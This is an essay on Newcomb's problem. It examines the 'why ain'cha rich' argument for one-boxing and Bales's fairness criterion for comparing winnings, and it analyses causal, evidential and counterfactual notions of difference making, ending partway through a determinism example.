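# Does Your Choice Make a Difference to the Opaque Box? Difference Making and Fair Comparison in Newcomb's Problem

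## Newcomb's problem and the argument that one-boxers end up richer

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when she does not know everything about her situation. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in his 1969 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever money she finds. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

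One-boxers therefore usually leave with a million dollars, and two-boxers with a thousand. Yet when the agent chooses, the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. After Martin Gardner described the puzzle in *Scientific American* in 1973, hundreds of readers wrote in, and Nozick sorted the first 148 letters. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) reports that 89 of these readers would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating, or thought that the conditions or the predictor could not exist.

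Philosophers are split too, largely according to which of two theories of rational choice they accept. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent picks the option that would be the best news about what she cares about. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she picks the option with the best expected causal effects. Followers of EDT one-box, and followers of CDT two-box.

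### Prediction, filling, choice

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, presents Newcomb's problem as a visit to a facility, which makes the order of events easy to follow. The agent first spends a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may measure her and consult her history. When she leaves, the predictor makes its prediction and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and nobody can alter the contents after that. She then goes into a second room, where she has pencil, paper and plenty of time to think before she chooses.

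The agent has to deliberate after the opaque box is filled. If she deliberated earlier, her thinking could causally influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT would not disagree. Neal also requires the predictor to be part of the physical world, with no direct view of the future.

The case has a few more stipulations. The agent knows the rules and the predictor's accuracy, but not the prediction. She cares only about money, values each extra dollar equally, and plays once, so she has no reputation to build. And nothing she knows about herself is better evidence of the prediction than her own choice. Neal illustrates this last point with a contestant who is a philosophy student. She knows that the predictor asked only about her studies and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her choice gives her no further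 evidence about it. Neal concludes that she does not face Newcomb's problem.

### The payoff table and the argument from dominance

The possible results fit in four cells.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column of the table, the lower figure is $1,000 larger than the upper one. An option that does better in every possible state of the world *dominates* the alternative, and it seems foolish to turn down a dominant option. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports this with the example of a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and has seen inside the opaque one. She will signal which choice would leave the agent better off, and she will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows her advice without seeing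 the signal, so there seems to be no reason not to follow it.

Dominance can mislead, however. Schwarz describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that skipping her studies is more fun in either case, and that she should therefore not study. Her table has the same shape as the one above, but she ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Reasoning by dominance is safe only when the states in the columns are independent of the acts, and "independent" has more than one meaning. The contents of the opaque box are *causally* independent of the agent's choice, since the choice comes too late to affect them, but not *probabilistically* independent of it, since learning that she one-boxed would be strong evidence that the box contains a million dollars.

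Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* puts the same payoffs in a table with different column headings, "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 in the first column and $0 in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither option dominates. Someone who expects the predictor to be correct will look at the first column and take one box. Which table to use depends on which kind of independence matters, and redrawing the table doesn't settle that.

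### Two scores for the same choice

Decision theorists usually compare options by their expected utility. Calculating it requires the agent's *credences*, which are her degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and the *utility*, or value to her, of each possible outcome. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by how probable it is if she takes that option, then adds the products. Suppose Schwarz's student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8 if she studies, compared with 5 and −2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

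The phrase "how probable it is if she takes that option" hides a choice between two readings. On the evidential reading it means the agent's credence in the outcome *given that* she takes the option, and the score is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × value(O),

where A is the option, O runs over the possible outcomes, and P(O | A) is her credence that A and O are both true, divided by her credence in A. On the causal reading, each outcome gets the weight of her credence that the option *would bring it about*:

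U(A) = Σ P(if she did A, O would result) × value(O).

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives both formulas and defines EDT as the view that a rational agent maximises V, and CDT as the view that she maximises U. The letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* explains their distinction, V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U measures how effectively the act serves the agent's goals. For the student, the two measures agree because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it.

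In Newcomb's problem they come apart. Take a predictor who is 99% accurate, meaning one who correctly foresees 99 of every 100 one-boxers and 99 of every 100 two-boxers. Both halves of that definition matter. If 99 people in 100 were two-boxers, a lazy predictor could forecast two-boxing every time and be right 99% of the time overall, and no one-boxer would ever find a cent. With the accuracy the same for both groups, and value measured in dollars, the evidential scores are

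V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

For the causal scores, let q be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot fill or empty the box, so the same q goes into both lines:

U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever probability q the agent gives to the opaque box being full. If she thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, she expects $501,000 from two-boxing and $500,000 from one-boxing. If she is almost certain that it is empty, with q at 0.01, she expects $11,000 from two-boxing and $10,000 from one-boxing. The predictor's accuracy affects the calculation only insofar as it helped her arrive at q.

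In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) connects the two scores with claims about what *will* happen and what *would* happen. One-boxers find it decisive that if they take one box they *will* be millionaires. Two-boxers, Lewis among them, find it decisive that if they took only one box they *would* be a thousand dollars poorer than they are going to be. Both claims can be true. Elsewhere Lewis complained that a theory built on V commends "managing the news", which means acting to get good news about things one cannot control.

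### How accurate the predictor has to be

The conflict does not need a near-perfect predictor. Write R for the accuracy. One-boxing has the higher evidential score when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough to make a follower of EDT leave the visible $1,000 behind. Lewis has a more general version, which allows the predictor to be better with one group than with the other. One-boxing has the higher V whenever the agent's credence in a full box given one-boxing exceeds her credence in a full box given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. Shrinking the prize raises the bar. If the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one, Neal points out, the threshold would be 0.55.

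Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal, who also favours two-boxing, thinks that many would still take only one. At that accuracy the evidential score is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing, so anyone who accepts V as the measure of a good choice should already take one box. Arguments from average winnings also favour one-boxing at low accuracy, since even at 51% one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

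### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Probably the most popular argument for one-boxing is based on those averages. Lewis reports it as a taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In 2018 the philosopher Adam Bales set out this "why ain'cha rich" argument in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows for a predictor who is 99% accurate.

- **P1.** People who one-box in Newcomb's problem finish with $990,000 on average.
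- **P2.** People who two-box finish with $11,000 on average.
- **P3.** So one-boxers finish far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
- **P4.** The agent knows all this before she decides.
- **C.** It is irrational for her to two-box.

In the second premise, Bales gives two-boxers' average winnings as $10,990. He credits a two-boxer whom the predictor got wrong with $1,000,000 and leaves out the visible $1,000 that she also collects. The omission lowers the average by $10, which doesn't affect the argument.

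CDT requires two-boxing, so if two-boxing is irrational, CDT gives bad advice. The fourth premise matters because a gambler who wins at terrible odds also ends up rich, and nobody thinks that this vindicates the bet. Unlike the gambler, one-boxers can say that their success was predictable. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes an earlier version of the argument, by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, that relies on this point. In their version, everyone can see that one-boxing has the better average return, so CDT is committed to an option that *foreseeably* does worse.

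Two-boxers generally grant the premises but dispute the step from P4 to C. As Nozick told Gardner's readers, someone who takes both boxes because of dominance fully expects to go home with $1,000 and still thinks it the better choice. Weatherson thinks that defenders of EDT cannot consistently take the step from P4 to C, because for almost any two theories one can construct a decision problem in which the first earns more on average and another in which the second does. Lewis replied that the predictor had set the riches aside for the irrational in advance. Schwarz makes a similar point on the two-boxers' behalf, noting that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket would not make anyone rich.

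The economist William Bamberger, one of Gardner's correspondents, had already objected to this step. He argued that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people, when the agent needs to know what each choice would pay *her*. Nozick thought the difficulty remained, because she needs probabilities to work out what each choice would pay her, and she still has to decide whether they should vary with her choice in the way the group averages do.

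Nozick defended taking both boxes by comparing Newcomb's problem with another case. A man knows that his father was either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, or T, who did not. The gene also inclines people towards scholarship. The man slightly prefers an academic career to baseball, but he realizes that choosing baseball would be evidence that T was his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father was. Nozick thought an act's influence on a state of the world should guide the choice, and that evidence that the state obtains was not enough. But Nozick also admitted that a clear case cannot by itself settle a hard one. Anyone who offers the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear than the choice of career, and the explanation must not give a reason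 to treat the two differently.

The dispute over the winnings therefore depends on whether the agent's choice *makes a difference to* the contents of the opaque box, in the everyday sense in which people ask whether there is any point in doing something. If it does, two-boxers lost $979,000 on average by choosing badly. If it doesn't, the two groups faced different boxes from the start, and comparing their winnings is unfair by Bales's criterion, which requires the agents' circumstances to be alike except for their decisions and what those decisions make a difference to.

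## When a comparison of winnings shows who chose well

Bales reached his criterion through a case about hair colour. Everyone in a group has either black or blonde hair and knows which. Each person can press a button labelled "black" or one labelled "blonde". The button that matches her hair pays her $1,000,000 if she is black-haired and $100 if she is blonde, and the other button pays nothing. Among people of each hair colour, 99% press the matching button.

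Suppose the group has equal numbers of blonde and black-haired members. Of every 100 people who press "black", 99 have black hair and win the million, and one is blonde and wins nothing, so the average is $990,000. People who press "blonde" average 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99. Blondes who press "blonde" still do as well as they can, because they would win nothing by pressing "black". The same is true of black-haired people who press "black", so only the 1% who press the button that doesn't match their hair choose badly. Anyone who judges the choices by the averages will wrongly conclude that the blondes who pressed "blonde" chose badly and that pressing "black" was rational for everyone.

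Comparing people with others of the same hair colour gets rid of the illusion.

| | Pressed "black" | Pressed "blonde" |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-haired people** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Blonde people** | $0 | $100 |

Among blondes, those who pressed "blonde" were $100 better off than those who pressed "black". The overall averages favored those who pressed "black" because nearly all of them could win a million dollars, while nearly everyone who pressed "blonde" could win at most $100.

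### Riches that come with a worse choice

The best button in Bales's case varies from person to person. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Bluecomb, in which the same option is best for everybody and the richer people turn it down. The boxes are those of Newcomb's problem, but the predictor is replaced by a highly reliable observer, who looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if her eyes seemed blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, faces these boxes every month and always takes only the opaque one. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Each believes every time that her decision is a one-off, and neither remembers the earlier rounds.

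Blue makes $1,000,000 nearly every month and Green makes $1,000. Yet Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time and gets nothing in return, and Green could never have done better.

CDT and EDT agree that Blue should take both boxes. CDT recommends this because her choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box. EDT recommends it because she already knows her eye colour, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. In other words, her knowledge *screens off* her choice from her eye colour. Someone who had not seen her eyes might still learn something about their colour from her choice.

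Wells treats the "why ain'cha rich" argument as an inference to the best explanation. The followers of some theory end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that the theory gives rational advice. Another version would assume that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. Wells rejects it because the expected return on an option is its evidential score, V, and no follower of CDT grants that V measures rationality.

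The explanatory version fails in Bluecomb. Wells imagines an "insane theory" that recommends one-boxing there and whose followers mostly happen to have blue eyes. They will be richer than the followers of a "sane theory" that recommends taking both boxes, but the explanation is their eye color, not their theory.

A one-boxer might answer that eye colour has nothing to do with choosing, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice itself. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) gives an example that is closer to Newcomb's problem in this respect. Contestants on a game show see two transparent cups and may take either the left cup alone or both. The right cup always holds $10. The left cup holds $100 if a predictor expected the contestant to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Fred sees $100 in his left cup and takes only that cup. Two other contestants, Erica and Chloe, find their left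 cups empty. Fred ends up richer than either of them, though he could have had $110. Erica is a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem and Chloe is a two-boxer, but they agree that Fred should have taken the $10 as well.

But some decision theorists would side with Fred. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that a study of rational decision making should compare the results of following whole theories, not of single acts. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, people who follow a theory that recommends leaving the $1,000 behind will tend to find the million in front of them. Blue is therefore the safer example, because following a theory cannot change anyone's eye colour.

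Misleading riches can also fall to two-boxers. The blog post *Poor one-boxers* imagines a pensioner who cares only about how much she can spend today. Each morning she receives a pension of $1,000 if she took two boxes the day before, and $100 if she took one. She then faces a small Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is 99% accurate, then on average a habitual one-boxer has

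$100 + 0.99 × $100 = $199

to spend each day, and a habitual two-boxer has

$1,000 + 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $110 = $1,011.

The two-boxers can now ask the one-boxers why they aren't rich. The post, whose author is a two-boxer, calls the question unfair. Each pensioner has already received today's pension when she chooses, and she doesn't care about tomorrow's, so the pension gives her no reason to choose either way. Without the pension, the one-boxers average $99 a day and the two-boxers $11, so the one-boxers can again ask the two-boxers why they aren't rich.

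### Coin Toss

Winnings are still sometimes a guide to good choices. In another of Wells's cases, Coin Toss, a box contains either a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on how a fair coin landed. The agent can take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson always takes it free and Dudley always pays.

| | Check in the box | Invoice in the box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking the box free** | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |
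| **Buying it for $3,000** | +$3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

Over the years Watson grows steadily richer and Dudley poorer, and in this case their fortunes do reflect their choices. Dudley finds a check as often as Watson does, but he ends up poorer because he keeps paying for something he could have had for free.

This becomes visible only over many months. In a single month, if each man's box depends on its own toss, Dudley has a one in four chance of beating Watson. He does so when he gets a check and Watson gets an invoice, which leaves Dudley $3,000 up and Watson $4,000 down.

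### The fairness criterion

Bales's fairness criterion is meant to tell comparisons that reflect rationality from those that do not. In full, it states that a comparison of what agents receive reflects how rational their decisions were *only if* the agents' circumstances are the same in everything except

- (a) the decision that each agent makes, and
- (b) the things that her decision makes a difference to.

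Exception (a) is needed because we can't compare decisions if everyone makes the same one. Exception (b) allows a good decision to lead to a better result. If passing an exam counted as an unfair advantage for students who had studied, no comparison could show that studying was worthwhile. The people being compared have to match in every other respect.

Greene describes such comparisons as experiments. A pharmacist testing a drug varies the treatment, records what happens to the disease, and controls for anything else that might affect the result. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment by varying the decision and recording the agent's gains. In these terms, Bales's hair-colour case is a trial in which nearly all the patients who took the drug were healthier to begin with.

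The criterion rules out that comparison because 99% of the people who press "black" have black hair, while 1% of those who press "blonde" do. Hair colour is not a decision anyone makes in the case, and pressing a button makes no difference to it, so neither exception applies. The criterion also rules out the comparison between Blue and Green, because of eye colour, and the pensioners' taunt, because of the pension already in hand. Comparing blondes with other blondes meets the criterion and gives the right answer.

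In many months of Coin Toss, Watson has a check in his box and Dudley has an invoice, and neither man's decision makes a difference to that. If the criterion required every agent to face the same box, it would exclude even this comparison. But Bales describes the groups in the hair-colour case as differing in the *distribution* of hair colour, which suggests a looser test for averages, where each circumstance should occur equally often in the groups compared. Coin Toss passes this test because, in the long run, half of Watson's boxes and half of Dudley's contain checks.

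#### What counts as a circumstance

Bales doesn't define "circumstances". The word has to cover the contents of the boxes, the payments attached to each button, and any trait those payments depend on, such as hair colour. It presumably doesn't cover everything about a person, because then even a difference in shoe size would make a comparison unfair.

Wells defines a circumstance in a way that excludes facts like shoe size. A circumstance is what Lewis called a *dependency hypothesis*, a full specification of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on her present actions. Coin Toss has two circumstances. If the box contains the check, the agent would gain $6,000 by taking it free or $3,000 by buying it. If it contains the invoice, she would lose $4,000 by taking it free or $7,000 by buying it.

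This is tidier, but it makes causation part of the definition. Lewis showed that an agent's present actions have no causal influence on which dependency hypothesis is true. Wells then requires that circumstances not differ systematically between the groups and allows no exception like (b), so by that standard the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers are not comparable. Bales's criterion is less strict. Even if "circumstances" means dependency hypotheses, someone who thinks a decision makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for can still use exception (b) to excuse a difference in the contents of the opaque box.

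#### Why passing the test is not enough

The criterion is stated with "only if", so a comparison must meet it to show who chose well, but can meet it and still mislead. For example, a gambler who wins at terrible odds may differ from someone who refused the same bet only in her decision and its consequences, but her win doesn't show that she was right to bet. Averaging over many bets would deal with this kind of luck.

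Counting more cases would not correct for false beliefs. If a pharmacy swaps the labels on two medicines, patients who ignore their doctors will recover more often than patients who follow instructions, however many patients one counts. Those who followed instructions still chose sensibly given the information they had.

Greene's remedy is to calculate the average winnings in an imagined situation where the agent's beliefs are accurate. Newcomb's problem needs this treatment too. Nozick originally specified only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, and her confidence doesn't imply anything about anyone's actual winnings. The familiar claim that one-boxers end up richer depends on her confidence being justified.

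#### In what sense the criterion is neutral

Bales calls the criterion neutral because it relies on the everyday notion of making a difference without analysing it, so followers of CDT and EDT can both accept it. They also reach the same result when they apply it to the hair-colour case, since pressing a button neither changes a person's hair colour nor tells her anything new about it.

Causal and evidential accounts of difference making disagree when a decision is evidence of something it does not cause. Greene explains the disagreement in terms of experiments. An experimenter who wants to know what an act causes will control for everything causally independent of the act, while one who wants to know what return it foreseeably brings will control only for what is *evidentially* independent of it. The criterion therefore can't settle Newcomb's problem without an analysis of difference making.

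### Difference making and rational choice

Bales gives difference making this role because he thinks it is closely connected with practical rationality, perhaps by the meaning of the words. People advise a friend against doing something because it won't make a difference, or urge her to do it because it will make a big one. They also talk of *influencing*, *shaping* or *changing* things. Bales observes that in all these cases they accept that what a person rationally ought to do depends on the difference her decisions make.

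The premise is natural, but not everyone would accept it without qualification. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, considers a person who could go for a leisure drive in a car that burns a lot of petrol. The climate will change just the same whether or not she goes, but she still seems to have a reason to stay at home, because by driving she would contribute to a bad outcome.

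A defender of the premise can reply that a person's decision does make a difference to whether she is among the contributors, and she may care about that. Whether this reply covers every such case is a question for ethics, and it hardly affects Newcomb's problem, where the agent acts alone and cares only about money.

Bales needs "makes a difference" to mean the same thing in this premise as in the fairness criterion. He argues that anyone who rejects the causal reading of the criterion has in effect already rejected CDT, and this follows only if the criterion and the theory of choice must use the same notion of difference making. The ordinary phrase doesn't guarantee that they do. McHugh (2024), in *An Analysis of Difference-Making*, proposes that something makes a difference if and only if something else holds when it is present and not when it is absent, and finds that many kinds of relations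 fit this description. A follower of CDT might hope to choose by one of these relations and judge whether comparisons are fair by another.

Suppose she decides what to do by what her acts cause, but when she compares winnings, she excuses any difference that the agents' decisions are evidence for. She must then accept the comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers as fair and count the full boxes in the one-boxers' favour. But by her own account of choice, the contents of the boxes gave them no reason to take one box. She is therefore crediting them for something that has no bearing on how well they chose, which was also the problem with hair colour.

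Bluecomb supports the same conclusion when difference making is read evidentially. To an onlooker who cannot see the agents' eyes, one-boxing is evidence of blue eyes and therefore of a full box. If the onlooker's evidence counted as difference making, exception (b) would allow the comparison between Blue and Green. To exclude that comparison, an evidential reading has to use the choosing agent's evidence, which is also the evidence she should use according to EDT.

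There is a good case for using one notion of difference making in both the fairness criterion and the verdict drawn from it, but it doesn't follow that only one notion is correct. In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales defends the view that rational permissibility is indeterminate and that CDT and EDT are each one way of making it precise. Someone who accepts this could read "makes a difference" causally on one occasion and evidentially on another, as long as she used the same reading for the criterion and the verdict each time.

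## Difference making as causation

Bales roughly states the causal analysis as the view that a decision makes a difference to something if it causes that thing to be more likely. Applying this analysis to the opaque box requires a more exact account of what a choice can influence. Decision theorists usually give such an account using Lewis's dependency hypotheses or causal graphs.

### Dependency hypotheses

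The two dependency hypotheses that matter in Newcomb's problem, one with the opaque box full and one with it empty, match the columns of the payoff table. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, write each as a set of conditionals, one for each option, stating what the agent would get if she took it. Lewis's version of the causal score, U, weights the outcomes by her credence in each hypothesis:

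U(A) = Σ C(K) × u(outcome of A if K is true),

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses, C is her credence and u is utility. The q of the earlier calculation was her credence in the hypothesis with the full box.

One can imagine a stranger hypothesis, on which the box would be full if she took it alone and empty if she took both. One-boxing would then pay $999,000 more than two-boxing. If she gave this hypothesis a credence of r, and the rest of her credence to the two ordinary ones, CDT would recommend one-boxing whenever

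r × $999,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000,

which means whenever r is above 0.001. So followers of CDT take both boxes only because they are almost certain that the contents do not depend on the choice. The story gives them good reason to be, since the predictor finishes with the box before they choose. (Some philosophers argue that the choice causes the contents all the same.)

The same three hypotheses help explain why, as Lewis held, her choice cannot change which one is true. Suppose the full-box hypothesis is true, and taking both boxes would make the empty-box hypothesis true instead. Taking both would then bring her $1,000. But according to the full-box hypothesis, taking both would bring her $1,001,000, so that hypothesis was false from the start, and the strange one was true. The true hypothesis already includes any influence she has, so she cannot use it to change which one is true.

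### The causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. The usual graph of Newcomb's problem begins with the agent's earlier disposition to take one box or two. Arrows run from this disposition to the prediction and to the choice. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the choice each have an arrow to the payoff.

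MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* why the graph must include the disposition. The prediction and the choice nearly always match, yet neither influences the other. If every arrow has to stand for a causal influence, only a common cause, here the disposition, can account for the match.

According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a follower of CDT evaluates an option by imagining that her act and everything causally downstream of it change while everything else stays the same. In this graph, only the payoff is downstream of the choice. The contents of the box are on the other branch.

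### The intervention calculation

To find out what a variable influences, one can imagine an *intervention*, in which something outside the graph sets the variable to a chosen value and the arrows into it no longer apply. For example, a barometer's falling needle is good evidence of a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down learns nothing about the weather, because air pressure no longer controls the needle.

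Let S be the agent's disposition, F the prediction, B the contents of the opaque box and D her choice. Without an intervention, the probability of any combination of these is a product with one factor per node, and each factor depends only on the nodes with arrows into it:

P(S, F, B, D) = P(S) × P(F | S) × P(B | F) × P(D | S).

An intervention that sets the choice to d, written do(D = d), removes the last factor and leaves the others alone:

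P(S, F, B | do(D = d)) = P(S) × P(F | S) × P(B | F).

The right-hand side doesn't contain d, so the probability of a full box is the same whether the intervention sets the choice to one-boxing or two-boxing.

Suppose that everyone acts on her disposition, that the predictor reads dispositions correctly 99 times in 100, and that a fraction s of the agents are disposed to one-box. Under either intervention, the probability of a full box is

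0.99 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s),

which comes to 0.5 when s is one half. The same calculation works with heads instead of probabilities. Take 100 agents disposed to one-box and 100 disposed to two-box. The predictor fills 99 boxes in the first group and one in the second. After that, an outsider makes all 200 agents take one box, or makes all 200 take both.

| | Opaque box is full | Agent gets the visible $1,000 |
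|---|---|---|
| **Agents who one-box by themselves** | 99 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| **Agents who two-box by themselves** | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| **Everyone made to one-box** | 100 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| **Everyone made to two-box** | 100 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The outsider cannot increase the number of full boxes by making people leave the $1,000 behind. On the causal analysis, then, the agent's decision makes a difference to whether she gets the visible $1,000 but not to what is in the opaque box.

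MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could in principle measure this by randomly assigning options to people similar to the agent. The experimenter would have to keep the predictor from foreseeing the assignments. Otherwise the predictor would fill the boxes to match them, and the experimenter would mistake its accurate predictions for an effect of the assigned options.

### Whether a choice is an intervention

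Nobody forces the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem, so it isn't obvious how an outsider's interventions are relevant to it. Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that this question underlies much of the dispute between CDT and EDT. In their view, the two camps disagree over whether the agent should ask how likely a full box is given *that she one-boxes*, or given *an action that brings it about* that she one-boxes.

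In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern develops a version of CDT based on the latter question. He adds a node for the agent's intervention, with an arrow from it to the act and no arrows into it. The act then has two causes, the intervention and whatever disposed her to act that way. Independent causes carry no information about each other when nothing is known about their common effect. So in Newcomb's problem, her intervention is no evidence about her disposition or the box. If she thinks of her options as interventions, she can choose by the evidential score, V, and still take both boxes.

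Stern illustrates the proviso about the common effect with Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with different suppliers. Normally, she would learn nothing about the dinner from finding out that the lunch was clean. But if she has woken up with food poisoning, finding this out would make her suspect the dinner. Similarly, an agent who already knew which option she was going to take could learn something about her disposition from her own intervention. Stern calls such choices "exotic". The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have this foreknowledge.

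The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* raises a different worry, that a person can be free to choose without her choice being an intervention in the technical sense. This is a good objection to building a theory of choice on the assumption that all options are interventions, but a much weaker one to the causal analysis of difference making. We know that a barometer needle makes no difference to the weather, even on days when nobody pushes it, because pushing it would not change the weather. Similarly, the agent's choice can arise from her disposition in the ordinary way and still have no influence on the box.

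### Backup causes

Causing something and making a difference to it are not always the same. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, uses cases where an action causes a good outcome that would have happened anyway. In one, you want a window broken and don't care how. Somebody else has just thrown a rock that would break it. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead.

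Your throw would cause the window to break but make no difference to whether it breaks, and there is no point in throwing. If "making a difference" just meant "causing", Bales's premise that rational choice depends on the difference you make would give you a reason to throw.

His rough formula avoids this because it requires that the decision cause the outcome to be *more likely*. The window is certain to break whether or not you throw, so your throw doesn't raise the chance of a broken window. If the other rock had only a 90% chance of hitting and yours were certain to hit, throwing would raise that chance by ten percentage points, and it might be worth the effort.

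Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, calls the two relations *token causation* and *causal influence*. Token causation holds between particular events, such as the throw and the breaking, and matters for praise and blame, so if you throw, you owe somebody a new window. Causal influence holds between questions, such as how you choose and what you win, and determines what is under your control. Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Intuitive Causal Decision Theory*, likewise concludes that the concept of causation used in every version of CDT is not the most intuitive one.

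A small change to Newcomb's problem creates a backup cause there too. Suppose a sponsor has promised $1,000 to anyone who leaves the transparent box behind. Two-boxing would still cause the agent to receive the $1,000 in that box, but she would be just as rich if she one-boxed, so CDT would be indifferent between the options. In the original problem, the choice is neither a token cause of the opaque box's contents nor an influence on them, so the causal verdict on that box is the same under either relation.

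### How many relations make a difference

McHugh's formal analysis shows that the phrase "makes a difference" leaves much open. The basic idea is that something holds when the difference-maker is present and does not hold when it is absent. On this idea alone, everything would trivially make a difference to itself, since every fact is present when it is present and not when it is absent. To exclude this case, McHugh replaces the difference-maker A with "not A" in the statement of the difference before checking it against the cases where A is absent. A relation is then a *difference-making relation* if, whenever it links A to B, some statement of the same form holds if A is true, and its counterpart with "not A" fails if A is false.

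Raising the probability of something passes this test. If A raises the probability of B by d, then the absence of A lowers it by

d × P(A) / P(not A).

Suppose that a quarter of the agents in Newcomb's problem one-box and that the predictor is 99% accurate. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.255. Learning that an agent one-boxed raises this probability by 0.735, to 0.99, and learning that she two-boxed lowers it by 0.245, to 0.01. One-boxing therefore stands in a difference-making relation to the box being full, although it does not causally influence whether the box is full.

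Lewis's causal dependence, on which the effect would not have occurred without the cause, also qualifies, but a full box does not causally depend on one-boxing. McHugh counts evidential support as well, and credits the point to Juan Comesaña and Carolina Sartorio.

Even token causation is a kind of difference making, including when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. The bottle would have broken without her, but Sartorio noticed an asymmetry. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, whereas her not throwing would not have broken it, because Billy's throw would have. There is no such asymmetry when a railway engineer flips a switch to send a train down the right-hand track instead of the left and the tracks rejoin before the station. Leaving the switch alone would have had as much to do with the train's arrival as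 flipping it did, so most people deny that she caused the train to arrive.

By this standard, the person who throws a rock at the window that would break anyway also makes a difference, but only to which rock breaks it, and she doesn't care about that. McHugh proves that the same relations count as difference-making under all theories of conditionals that meet some mild assumptions. There are many such relations, including both causal dependence and evidential support. A defender of the causal analysis therefore has to argue that causal influence is the relation that matters for choice, since this doesn't follow from the meaning of "making a difference".

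### Causes or counterfactuals

Hedden thinks causation is the wrong relation even for people who take both boxes. He defends *counterfactual decision theory*, which evaluates an action by the outcomes that would likely obtain if the agent performed it. Decision theorists have usually treated this as one way of formulating CDT. Hedden thinks it is a different and better theory, because what an action causes differs from what counterfactually depends on it in three kinds of case, one of which includes the window example.

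An action can also constitute something good rather than cause it. For example, you can go for a walk before dinner or stay at home. You like walks, and you would rather have cake than jello afterwards, but somebody has already made the dessert, so your choice can't affect it. The walk doesn't cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would seem to leave out its value.

The last kind involves determinism. You must take either bet A or bet B. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you will take bet A.

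| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | +$1 | −$10 |
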